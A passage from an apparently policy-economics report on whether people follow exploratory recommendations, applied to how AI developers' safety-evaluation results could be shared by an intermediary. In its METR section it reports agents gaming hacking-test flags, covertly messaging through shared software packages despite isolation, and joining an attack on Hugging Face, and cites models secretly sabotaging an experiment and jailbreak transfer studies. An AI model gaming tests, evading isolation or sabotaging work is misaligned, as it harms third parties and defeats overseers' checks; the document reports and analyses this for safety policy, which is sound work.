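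## Experiments on whether people follow exploratory recommendations

An incentive-compatible policy works in practice only if people see that following it is worthwhile. They must work out what a recommendation implies about results the planner has hidden, and several experiments give evidence on whether people can do this. The participants were individuals, mostly playing for small sums. A firm would have more at stake and could pay someone to do the calculation. It might also compete with the firms that learn from its trials, whereas no participant in these experiments lost anything when others learned from their results.

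### A recommendation designed to help the group

Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the ‘Greater Good’*, recruited 2,600 people online and put them in groups of four. Each group had two options, A and B, each with room for two people. Everyone named the option they preferred. A computer then went through the four in random order and gave each person their choice if it still had room.

Option A paid everyone 300 points. Option B's payoff varied from person to person, and in the first scenario it was 500 with probability 0.2, 300 with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.2. Some participants knew only these odds, while others knew exactly what B would pay them. A third set knew the odds and received a private recommendation from a computer that had access to all four payoffs. They also knew that the recommendations were meant to maximize the group's total.

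In theory, the recommendation does better than full information. Someone who knows that B would pay them 300 is indifferent between the options, and may take a place that would have paid someone else 500. Someone who is told only to choose B can infer that they are one of the two people who should have it. Given the odds, B will then pay them 500 with a probability of 39 percent, 300 with 60 percent and 100 with only 1 percent, so following the advice is worth 74 points on average and carries almost no risk. Advice to choose A is worth just as much. Yet 31 percent of people told to choose B refused, as did 20 percent of those told to choose A.

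In the second scenario, each of B's possible payoffs was 100 points lower. A person told to choose B could then expect only 274 points from it, so a self-interested person should refuse. Still, 38 percent of those told to choose B complied, compared with 95 percent of those told to choose A.

| Information | Average group total, first scenario | Average group total, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
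| Odds only | 1,195 | 1,010 |
| Odds and a recommendation | 1,262 | 1,031 |
| Own payoffs | 1,278 | 1,077 |
| Best possible, on average | 1,348 | 1,148 |

In the first scenario, recommendations raised the total by 67 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with the odds alone. Full information raised it by 16 points more than recommendations did, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). In the second scenario, full information beat recommendations by 46 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation (p = 0.005), and recommendations did not significantly improve on the odds alone.

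Dasgupta and colleagues had simulated the game beforehand and found that recommendations would beat full information only if at least 70 to 80 percent of people followed them, depending on what the others did. In the first scenario, 74 percent followed them, so the policy may have failed by a fairly small margin.

### Why people refused good advice

Dasgupta and colleagues attribute the wrong choices mainly to misunderstanding. Almost two-thirds of participants made at least one mistake in a quiz about the rules. In the second scenario, 23 percent of these participants chose the wrong option, compared with 15 percent of those who made no mistakes. Altruism and a wish to please the experimenters explained little.

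This explanation works better for people who followed bad advice than for those who refused good advice. In the first scenario, quiz mistakes did not predict who would refuse. The participants' own accounts are more helpful. About half did not mention the recommendation or said they had ignored it. About 62 percent explained their choice in terms of risk, and of these, 58 percent had weighed the risks and benefits of the two options while 38 percent had just taken the safe one. Many seem to have judged B by its original odds, without considering what the recommendation implied about it. If so, the policy failed because it relied, as every pooling policy does, on people making that inference.

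The exploratory recommendations in the theoretical models are harder to accept than the one in this experiment. In Kremer and colleagues' example, most explorers are exactly indifferent, while here people turned down an average gain of 74 points. However, a planner with many agents doesn't need all of them to comply. If 38 percent accept a recommendation that is slightly against their interests, the planner gets its first trial after two or three agents on average. But people who misunderstand the rules would then do more than their share of the exploring, and the guarantee that nobody expects to lose by complying would not protect them.

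Private messages may add to the difficulty. Dasgupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Ziegler (2023) in which people followed private signals less often than public ones, partly because they disliked the complexity and being treated differently from others. In theory, the private signals should have worked better.

In the main experiment, the people who gained from someone's compliance were in the same group at the same time, so nobody explored on behalf of later agents. Participants faced each scenario only once, without feedback, and earned £2.36 on average. The compliance rates are therefore a poor guide to how firms would behave. A firm that did the calculation would accept the good advice and refuse the bad advice more often than these participants did.

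### Advice that keeps changing

People who receive advice repeatedly can also judge an adviser by how it behaves. In *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022) studied this with about 600 people who played a bandit game online. In each round, a player opened one of ten boxes and received points. Each box had a fixed average payoff, and players had 70 rounds to find the good ones before the game started again with new boxes.

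After three games alone, most players received advice from an algorithm for another three. The algorithm recommended the box with the highest score, where

score = estimated average payoff + φ × uncertainty about that estimate

A higher φ makes the algorithm more exploratory. Bao and colleagues set φ to 0.4, 1.4 or 3.3. In simulations where the algorithm played alone, it earned about 61 points per round at both the lowest and highest settings, so neither setting gave better advice overall.

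| Advice | Rounds in which the player chose the recommended box, out of 70 | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.9 |
| Mostly exploiting (φ = 0.4) | 57 | 60.4 |
| Balanced (φ = 1.4) | 54 | 60.8 |
| Mostly exploring (φ = 3.3) | 35 | 60.0 |

Players chose the exploratory algorithm's box only half the time. Some of the gap between it and the exploiting algorithm is an artifact, because an exploiting algorithm often recommends the box the player would have opened anyway. Bao and colleagues therefore also looked at whether players preferred an algorithm that explored about as much as they did. Instead, players were more likely to follow an algorithm that explored less than they did, and how often its recommendation changed from round to round explained most of this pattern. The researchers suggest that people may take consistency as a sign of expertise, but the experiment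 did not test this directly.

The benefit of the exploratory advice is less clear. Players who received it earned 1.1 points more per round than players without advice, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Earnings did not differ significantly among the three kinds of advice. In the journal version, Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues (2025) conclude that players did benefit from the exploratory algorithm but were reluctant to follow its advice, whether or not they had ignored the same recommendation before.

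These players had a better reason to explore than the agents in most of the models, because they could use what they learned in later rounds. A conflict between their own interests and other people's therefore can't explain their reluctance. But an agent who gets a single recommendation never sees the planner's advice change, so the problem is more likely to affect regular users of a service, or a firm that receives a series of recommendations from the same source.

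### Free-riding when everyone sees the results

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested the exponential bandit model with 100 people at a university in Sydney. Players in groups of two or three chose each second between a safe option that paid 10 points per second and a risky one that was equally likely to be good or bad. A good risky option paid lump sums of 2,500 points at random moments, averaging 25 points per second, and a bad one paid nothing. Each game ended at a random time, after two minutes on average.

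All players could see their partners' choices and payoffs. In half the groups, the risky option had the same quality for everyone, so one player's success proved that it was good for all of them. In the other half, each player's risky option was good or bad independently, so partners' results gave a player no information about their own option.

| | Pairs, same quality | Pairs, independent quality | Threes, same quality | Threes, independent quality |
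|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the risky option | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| The same, at beliefs where theory predicts free-riding | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time with exactly one player exploring | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Average payoff | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

Players who learn from each other's failures have good reason to give up sooner, so the first row alone would not prove free-riding. The second row compares players who should have had similar beliefs, which removes most of this effect, and the gap remains. Players often left the exploring to a single partner. Those who could learn from each other still earned more, although for pairs the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

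Some of the reduction in exploration was not strategic. Players with useful partners also explored less at the start, when even a selfish player should have chosen the risky option. But many players kept exploring after so many failures that a selfish player should have stopped. In the games that reached this point, pairs still spent about half their time on the risky option.

When agents see each other's choices but not their results, Renault and colleagues' bounds rely on agents inferring that a player who stops has had only failures. In the Sydney experiment, about 80 percent of players with independent options explored continuously and then stopped for good, but only about 30 percent of players who could learn from partners did. Most of the players with partners switched back and forth between the options. A decision to stop may therefore reveal much less than it does in the theory.

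Free-riding also reduced payoffs only slightly in this game. Hoelzemann and Klein calculate that pairs who had to obey a planner would expect 1,715 points each, and that the equilibria they consider lower this by only 16 to 27 points. The experiment had no planner and nobody withheld results, so it measures the free-riding that delayed disclosure is meant to reduce but doesn't test whether delay reduces it. Firms might also behave differently from the players, because a firm could lose out when a rival uses its discovery, whereas a player lost nothing when a partner did.

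### Whether people respond to a sender's commitment

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) varied a sender's ability to commit in a laboratory version of the prosecutor's problem from *Bayesian Persuasion*. The sender first announced a policy for what message to send in each case, then learned the facts and could privately choose a different policy. With a known probability, the computer used the announced policy, and otherwise it used the revised one. This probability set the sender's level of commitment, from none at zero to full at one.

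Fréchette and colleagues found that receivers relied more on the announced policy when it was more likely to be binding. Senders also behaved broadly as predicted. When they were free to lie, they revealed much more in the announced policy than in the revision, and greater commitment made communication more informative. When they could withhold the facts but not misstate them, greater commitment made communication less informative. Without commitment, a receiver should treat silence as bad news, which pushes the sender to disclose. A sender who can commit to also staying silent in some good cases can hide more.

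When a sender is fully committed to a disclosure policy, a ban on lying should not affect what receivers learn, because the sender can convey the same information under either rule. In the experiment, however, receivers learned more when lying was impossible. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness" among some senders, who behaved as if their announced policies did not bind them. Officials who design a disclosure policy by hand might make the same mistake, which a planner could avoid by running its policy in software.

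Receivers make mistakes too. Fréchette and colleagues cite experiments by Jin and others (2020) in which people were not suspicious enough when a sender chose to reveal nothing. This mistake would make it easier for a planner to withhold bad news, but people who underestimate what is missing can't judge whether following a recommendation is in their interest.

In this experiment, the computer enforced the commitment, and receivers knew exactly how strong it was. The results therefore suggest that people respond sensibly to commitment when they know how strong it is. They do not show how a firm would judge a planner's promise, or what evidence would convince the firm to believe it.

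### Evidence from working platforms

Field studies have found that recommendations change what people choose on services such as Google News, YouTube, Spotify and the furniture retailer Wayfair. A recommendation may persuade people that something is good, or it may simply make them notice it. A planner that wants to know whether people trust its advice needs to measure persuasion separately, but many studies compare personalized recommendations with a list of popular items, which doesn't separate the two effects.

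*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) separated them on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers took the 750 films the site predicted the user would like most and divided them at random into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. The researchers drew users' attention to some films in the first and second groups by asking what they expected of them. Films in the third group were neither recommended nor asked about.

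Over six months, users watched 1.2 percent of the films in the third group. Drawing attention to a film raised this to 1.4 percent, and making it available for recommendation raised it to 3.0 percent, so attention accounted for only a small part of the effect of recommendation. Recommendations also moved users' expectations towards the site's predictions, especially for films they had been unsure about.

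That last result is encouraging for a planner, since people are usually unsure about options that nobody has tried. But Aridor and colleagues recommended only films that the site already expected the user to like. They therefore tested whether people act on honest advice, but not how people would respond if the site sometimes recommended a film because it knew too little about it. A recommendation also raised the chance that users opened a film's details page from 1.2 to 5.7 percent, and what they read there could put them off an exploratory choice. A firm deciding whether to run an expensive trial would presumably check a recommendation much more carefully than someone choosing a film.

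Platforms can also publish ratings and let users decide. In an online experiment reported in *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) found that ratings raised participants' earnings when everyone ranked the products the same way. When tastes differed, average ratings left overall earnings unchanged and shifted money towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favor. This is evidence about the value of shared results, since the ratings did not include recommendations to explore.

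The Waze case is closer to the planner's problem. Kremer and colleagues cite an admission by the company's president, which is evidence that a working service does explore. It doesn't show how many drivers followed the exploratory routes or whether they knew why they had received them. Drivers who assume that every route is the fastest known one may comply only because they don't realize they are exploring.

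A field experiment could test whether drivers follow a navigation app's directions because they trust it or because they don't know it explores. Researchers could tell a random half of drivers that the app sometimes sends people on little-known routes to collect information. If those drivers then ignored its directions more often than the others, some of the app's exploration would depend on users not knowing the policy. The experiment would measure only drivers' willingness to risk a few minutes' delay, a much smaller loss than a firm risks in a trial that might force it to postpone a product.

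## Who holds AI developers' evaluation results today

No one sees every AI developer's test results, whereas the planner in the models sees every agent's. Each company keeps most of its results private, and outside bodies see some of them under separate agreements, most of which are voluntary. These bodies withhold results to protect trade secrets, national security or the tests themselves, and there is no public evidence that any of them does so to get a developer to run a test.

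### What a safety evaluation produces

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could or would cause serious harm. Some evaluations measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. Others test how a model behaves when it works unsupervised, or how easily users can get around its safeguards. The tester gives the model many tasks, records what it does and scores the outcome.

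In a hacking test called ExploitGym, an AI agent (a model that can carry out many steps on a computer) receives software with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag". The main result is the share of tasks completed. The tester also gets a transcript of each attempt, which often includes the model's written reasoning.

Scores alone can mislead. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that in July 2026 AI agents OpenAI was testing worked out how to produce ExploitGym's flags, which are meant to show that an agent has hacked the target software, without hacking it. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the flags would have passed.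 An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were also impossible to exploit in the intended way, so failing on one of them did not show that a model was harmless. Someone who saw only the scores could have missed both problems. A useful intermediary would therefore need the transcripts, which can contain trade secrets.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests models from several leading developers, often before release. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it has no power to block a release. It reports its findings to the developer concerned and publishes a selection, leaving out commercially sensitive and security-sensitive details. In May 2024, it published results for five models without naming them. Later that year, it and its American counterpart published joint reports on named models from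 Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute has not announced any arrangement for sharing one developer's confidential results with another.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the three further agreements, with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026. NIST renegotiated the first two to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

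By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards so evaluators can see what a model can do when it is less restricted. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow classified testing.

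The center has agreements with five developers, so, somewhat like the planner, it can see results from all of them, though mainly from tests it runs itself. The agreements are meant to support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. So a developer can expect to hear about faults in its own model. Neither the center nor the companies have announced any arrangement for sharing the results of tests on one developer's model with another developer.

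An executive order of June 2, 2026 also created a voluntary government review of powerful models before release, as PPC Land reported in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The administration finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Participating companies may know the rules, but outsiders can't check how the government handles what it learns.

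The center's independence is also in doubt. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence." That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a recent request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office. The center had a new director in May, but by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

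### The Frontier Model Forum and the outside auditors

The Frontier Model Forum is the only candidate created partly to share information between developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry nonprofit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, threats and worrying AI capabilities.

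The agreement covers warnings more than complete test results, and members have considerable discretion over what they share. A company could tell the others about a new way around its model's safeguards without revealing how the model scored on a weapons test. Members share this information confidentially, so outsiders can't tell how much they share.

The role of outside auditors is newer. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

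In December, the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the audits have no deadline.

Each auditor will report to the board of the company it audits. If two companies hired the same firm, it would know about both, but the accord has no provision for passing findings between them. An audit of controls may also produce no new evidence about a model, because an auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works without testing the model. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could share general lessons from the audits there.

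### What developers already publish or report

Developers release a system card with most major models. It summarizes the safety tests and often includes findings from outside testers, but the developer largely decides which tests to describe and in how much detail. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed. They needed no intermediary, and they published the results, so every other developer could read them.

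State laws add to what developers must disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

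Unlike the voluntary testers, the office is thus legally entitled to confidential information from every large developer. But it receives incident reports and summaries, not transcripts. A poor test result usually doesn't count as a "critical safety incident", because the law reserves that term for serious events, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized annual report on the incidents. Other developers may learn from it that something went wrong, but perhaps not enough to know what to test.

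Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, whereas audits under the White House accord are voluntary. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), described the Illinois audit requirement as the first in any state.

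### What METR saw at OpenAI, and what it could publish

METR works with several developers, each of which decides whether to give it access and on what terms. METR's investigation of the ExploitGym agents shows in unusual detail what this access involves. METR also publishes overviews, including its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which charts incidents by how far AI agents overstepped their instructions and how much they tried to conceal.

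OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents explored for the benefit of the rest, running experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. Agents that believed they had already disqualified themselves, and so had little left to lose, sometimes took part.

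Two METR staff members and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and obtained more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR noted that this material was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and shared a broader set, which raised the total to about 1,300. Because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

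OpenAI set the dates that the investigation examined. The investigation did not cover a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of the incident or its planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication, although METR's work informed it.

METR and OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, and that OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model involved.

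Readers had one protection against misleading cuts. METR stated at the top of the public report whether it thought OpenAI had removed anything important without the text acknowledging it, and it said OpenAI had not. This helps readers judge a censored document, but they still depend on METR's judgment, and METR depends on developers for access. METR acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

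The public version still included a finding that other developers could use. The agents had communicated through a shared store of software packages that nobody had intended as a message board, and METR noted reports of similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. Any developer that runs many agents at once can now check its own systems for this weakness. Publication made this possible, because METR has announced no arrangement for passing one developer's confidential results to another.

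The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR had urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. OpenAI's terms allowed less than that. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations.

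### How American airlines pool safety data

Airlines also share data about flights that ended safely. In 2007, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry launched a program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. Airlines contribute data recorded in flight, which might show that a plane approached a runway too fast. They also contribute reports in which pilots and other staff describe safety problems, including their own mistakes.

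The raw data go to the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that holds them under agreements with the airlines. MITRE removes identifying details and combines the records. The FAA, which regulates the airlines, sees the combined results but not an individual airline's raw data. Participating airlines get industrywide findings and benchmarks to compare with their own records. An airline might learn that its planes make unstable approaches to a certain airport more often than average, but not which of its competitors do better.

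Legal protections make airlines more willing to contribute. Federal law protects safety information they submit voluntarily from public disclosure, and FAA rules generally bar the agency from using the recorded flight data to punish an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines also have a reason to join because participants receive the benchmarks. This arrangement is a mild version of the policy Cabrera sketched, in which agents who skip their trials lose access to the results.

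Like the planner, MITRE sees many competitors' data and returns only part of what it knows. But it withholds names to get airlines to share their data, not to get them to try something they would otherwise avoid. Flight recorders already run on every trip, whereas an AI developer has to pay for a safety evaluation and may have to delay a release because of the results.

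## Whether selective disclosure could induce AI safety testing

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to withhold AI test results to encourage more testing. The closest proposals would spread results more widely. In August 2026 a coalition of companies drafted plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of security incidents and near misses and turn them into guidance for everyone (Linux Foundation, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026). Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a system that can send one flaw report to several developers, because recipients rarely pass such reports on (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for independent auditors who would read companies' private information and publish their conclusions. The case for selective disclosure therefore has to draw on the recommendation models, which economists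 built with films, routes and restaurants in mind.

### A test that looks unprofitable

Suppose AI developers suspect a type of failure, such as AI agents that are meant to work in isolation exchanging messages through shared software, as OpenAI's did. Each developer can test its own model for this. If the failure is real, the developer finds and fixes it before it causes an incident, which is worth 1 to the developer. If it isn't, the developer gains nothing. The test costs 0.4, including the repair and any delay to a release. Developers think the failure is real with probability 0.35, so the expected benefit of testing is 0.35, which is less than the cost, and none of them runs the test. Yet if one developer tested and found the failure, others would learn from the result that they should look for it too.

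An intermediary holds several developers' results and decides what to tell each of them. Che and Hörner's two-period film model fits this case if a test that finds a failure replaces a good film. Evidence of a failure then counts as good news, because it makes the test worth running. If the failure is real, the intermediary has a 0.2 chance of already holding evidence of it. One group of developers is about to release models, and an equally large group will release theirs later. The intermediary multiplies the second group's payoffs by 0.9.

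Of 100 such suspicions, 35 would be correct, and the intermediary would have evidence for seven of those. Of the other 93, 28 would be correct, or 30 percent. A developer that tests only for the seven gains 0.6 per test, or 4.2 in total. Testing for all 93 others would lose it 93 × 0.4 − 28, or 9.2. The intermediary can therefore recommend a test without evidence in 4.2/9.2 of these cases, about 46 percent, before developers stop following its recommendations. Each developer then receives about 49 recommendations, of which about 20, or 40 percent, concern real failures, just enough for testing to break even.

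| Policy, over 100 suspicions | Real failures confirmed | First group, per developer | Second group, per developer | Total, counting the second group at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 7 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Unwarranted recommendations in 46% of cases | about 20 | 0 | 11.9 | 10.7 |
| First-best, if developers had to obey | 35 | −5 | 21 | 13.9 |

Selective disclosure raises the total by about a third, but only within a narrow range of costs. If the test cost less than 0.35, developers would run it without being persuaded. If it cost more than 0.45, the first group would lose more from the unwarranted recommendations than the second would gain. The totals also leave out the public's gain whenever a developer fixes a dangerous failure. Counting that gain would justify more tests, but it wouldn't make developers accept more recommendations, because each developer weighs only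 its own costs and benefits.

### Developers who compare notes

Suppose the intermediary sends private recommendations to six developers. When it has evidence, it tells all six to test. When it has none, each developer independently has a 46 percent chance of being told to test. If the developers compare messages and at least one was told nothing, they know there is no evidence, and nobody tests. They test only if all six were told to, which happens less than 1 percent of the time when there is no evidence.

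An intermediary would have to assume that AI developers talk to one another, even though antitrust law might deter them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that AI companies worry about regulators' scrutiny if they work together on safety, but members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, already have a channel designed to comply with antitrust law. By February 2026 they had used it to exchange collections of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* (2026).

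It can avoid this problem by making one random draw for all developers. For each suspicion without evidence, it recommends the test to all developers with probability 0.46, and otherwise to none. Developers then learn nothing by comparing messages, because all the messages are the same. Che and Hörner note that in the two-period case this does as well as private recommendations. The first group faces the same odds, and the second group is just as likely to benefit from new evidence. The equivalence holds only because exploration ends after one round.

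Some of the testing would also be redundant. In the film model, evidence arrives in proportion to the number of viewers, whereas one thorough test might settle whether a class of failure exists. Six developers would then each pay for a test when one developer's test would have been enough.

### What the intermediary knows that developers don't

The policy depends on the intermediary having evidence that developers lack. If developers heard about half of the seven supported failures from other sources, the intermediary could recommend only 23 percent of the unsupported tests instead of 46 percent. If they heard about all seven, it could recommend none of them. The Forum's agreement is already one such source, and SAFE and FLARE-AI would add others, so withholding information would achieve less as developers shared more.

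Some evidence, such as full transcripts and the results of classified tests, will probably not be shared through these channels. The American testing center could therefore have information about weapons-related failures that no single company has.

Developers also know things that the intermediary doesn't. One may have privately run the test and found nothing, so it will refuse the recommendation. Chakarov and colleagues showed that this kind of private knowledge can defeat any policy that requires everyone to obey, but that a planner who tolerates refusals may still succeed. With six developers watching one another, though, the other five would easily notice a refusal and might guess the reason.

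### Whether a failure in one model predicts a failure in another

The second group benefits only if a failure found in one developer's model is likely to be in other models too. Suppose that when a class of failure is real, each model has it with probability q. The worked case used q = 1. If q is 0.7, developers accept unwarranted recommendations in only 12 percent of cases, and full disclosure gives a higher total. Selective disclosure gives the higher total only if q is at least 0.89.

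Experiments suggest that this depends on how broadly one defines the failure. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put twelve models from six developers in a simulated AI laboratory and asked each to carry out an experiment it had earlier objected to. Every model interfered with the experiment without permission in at least some of its 20 runs, but most of them told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models never did so in 200 runs combined. Another developer that learned of Gemini's secret sabotage would have been right to test its own model for unauthorized interference, but would probably have found no secret sabotage. Lynch and colleagues caution that they developed the scenario on a few of the models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version that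 would provoke it.

Weaknesses in safeguards show a similar pattern. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same data from different random starting points. The most effective tenth of prompts against one model worked 93 percent as often against another, and 92 percent as often against one whose training data also differed. Yet the most effective type of attack was the same in only 27 percent of pairs trained on the same data. Leading developers' models are far larger, so these figures may not apply to them. The results tentatively suggest that an intermediary should recommend tests for broad classes of failure and not expect a particular attack to carry over, though broad tests are likely to cost more.

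### What a developer gains by testing

Companies have private reasons to run safety evaluations. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists regulation among them, and notes that the work can teach a company how to make its systems more capable. But failing an evaluation can damage a company's reputation, so companies may design evaluations that are easy to pass. A developer could follow the intermediary's recommendation by running a weak test that finds nothing. The intermediary would then mistake the result for evidence of safety, which is worse than having no test.

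The model also leaves out what happens to a developer that finds a failure. The developer's report could reach a regulator, a court or the press. If that risk added 0.1 to the cost of testing, developers would accept unwarranted recommendations in only 19 percent of cases, and full disclosure would be the better policy.

A promise of confidentiality could reduce this cost. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) compared firms that must disclose what they learn about their products' dangers with firms that are allowed to stay silent. Firms allowed to stay silent investigate more, because they can keep bad results to themselves. The additional good results sometimes benefit the public enough to make up for the hidden bad ones. The two rules work equally well if firms must always compensate the people they harm, since customers then don't need to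 know the risk.

This supports keeping a developer's name and results confidential, but not sending recommendations without evidence. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, each firm makes a different product, so firms learn nothing from one another's results. Polinsky and Shavell also point out that a government that could perfectly control how much firms investigate should require them to disclose everything they find. A law requiring the tests would remove the need for persuasion if regulators could specify a good test.

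### Whether developers would report honestly

An intermediary that relies on developers' reports learns only what they choose to tell it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe confidentiality agreements that keep outside researchers from publishing flaws, and companies with an incentive to play down how serious the flaws are. Rivalry adds a problem that doesn't arise in the recommendation models, because a developer could exaggerate a danger so that its competitors spend time testing for it, or hide a real one so that they don't learn from it.

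Reporting rules can also discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and there is no legal standard for how thorough those assessments must be, it has an incentive to assess less. A duty to report to an intermediary would create the same incentive.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes protecting companies from liability for what they report, penalizing those that misreport, and using auditors to help detect misreporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also asks for clearer legal protection. The SAFE draft has no such protection, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), and its backers are relying on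 the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats. An intermediary that runs its own tests depends less on developers' honesty, but it still needs access to their models, and developers can withdraw that access if they dislike how it uses the results.

### Whether the intermediary would keep to its policy

The intermediary has the same temptation as the film platform. In the worked case, it could raise the total from 10.7 to 13.9 by recommending every unsupported test, as long as developers still trusted it. If they stopped trusting it, only the second group would benefit from the intermediary's seven findings, and the total would fall to 3.8, less than half of what full disclosure achieves.

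*Explainable Information Design* (2025) notes that it is unclear how anyone could credibly commit to a random disclosure policy in practice. As with the films, developers would be slow to detect cheating by the intermediary from test results, because the share of recommended tests that found something would fall only from 40 to 35 percent. The number of recommendations would double, but developers would notice this only if they knew how many suspicions the intermediary had considered.

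A technical solution seems possible. The intermediary could register each suspicion and its evidence with an auditor, let software make the random draw, and have the auditor check the record later. The auditor would need access to the same secrets as the intermediary and would have to resist pressure from a government or an industry that wanted more or fewer tests. A rule to disclose everything is easier to check, because any developer whose finding never reached the others could complain.

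### A few rivals that can wait

The viewers in the film model choose once and don't compete. AI developers release one model after another, and they compete intensely.

A developer that can postpone its test has an incentive to do so. Under the policy in the worked case, testing in the first group is worth nothing on average, while waiting for the others' results is worth 11.9, or 10.7 after discounting. If every developer waits, no results are produced, as with the citizens in Chen and colleagues' vaccine model. Release dates limit this problem, because a developer that must ship a model next month can't wait a year for evidence about it. But it can still skip the test now and use the others' results for its next model.

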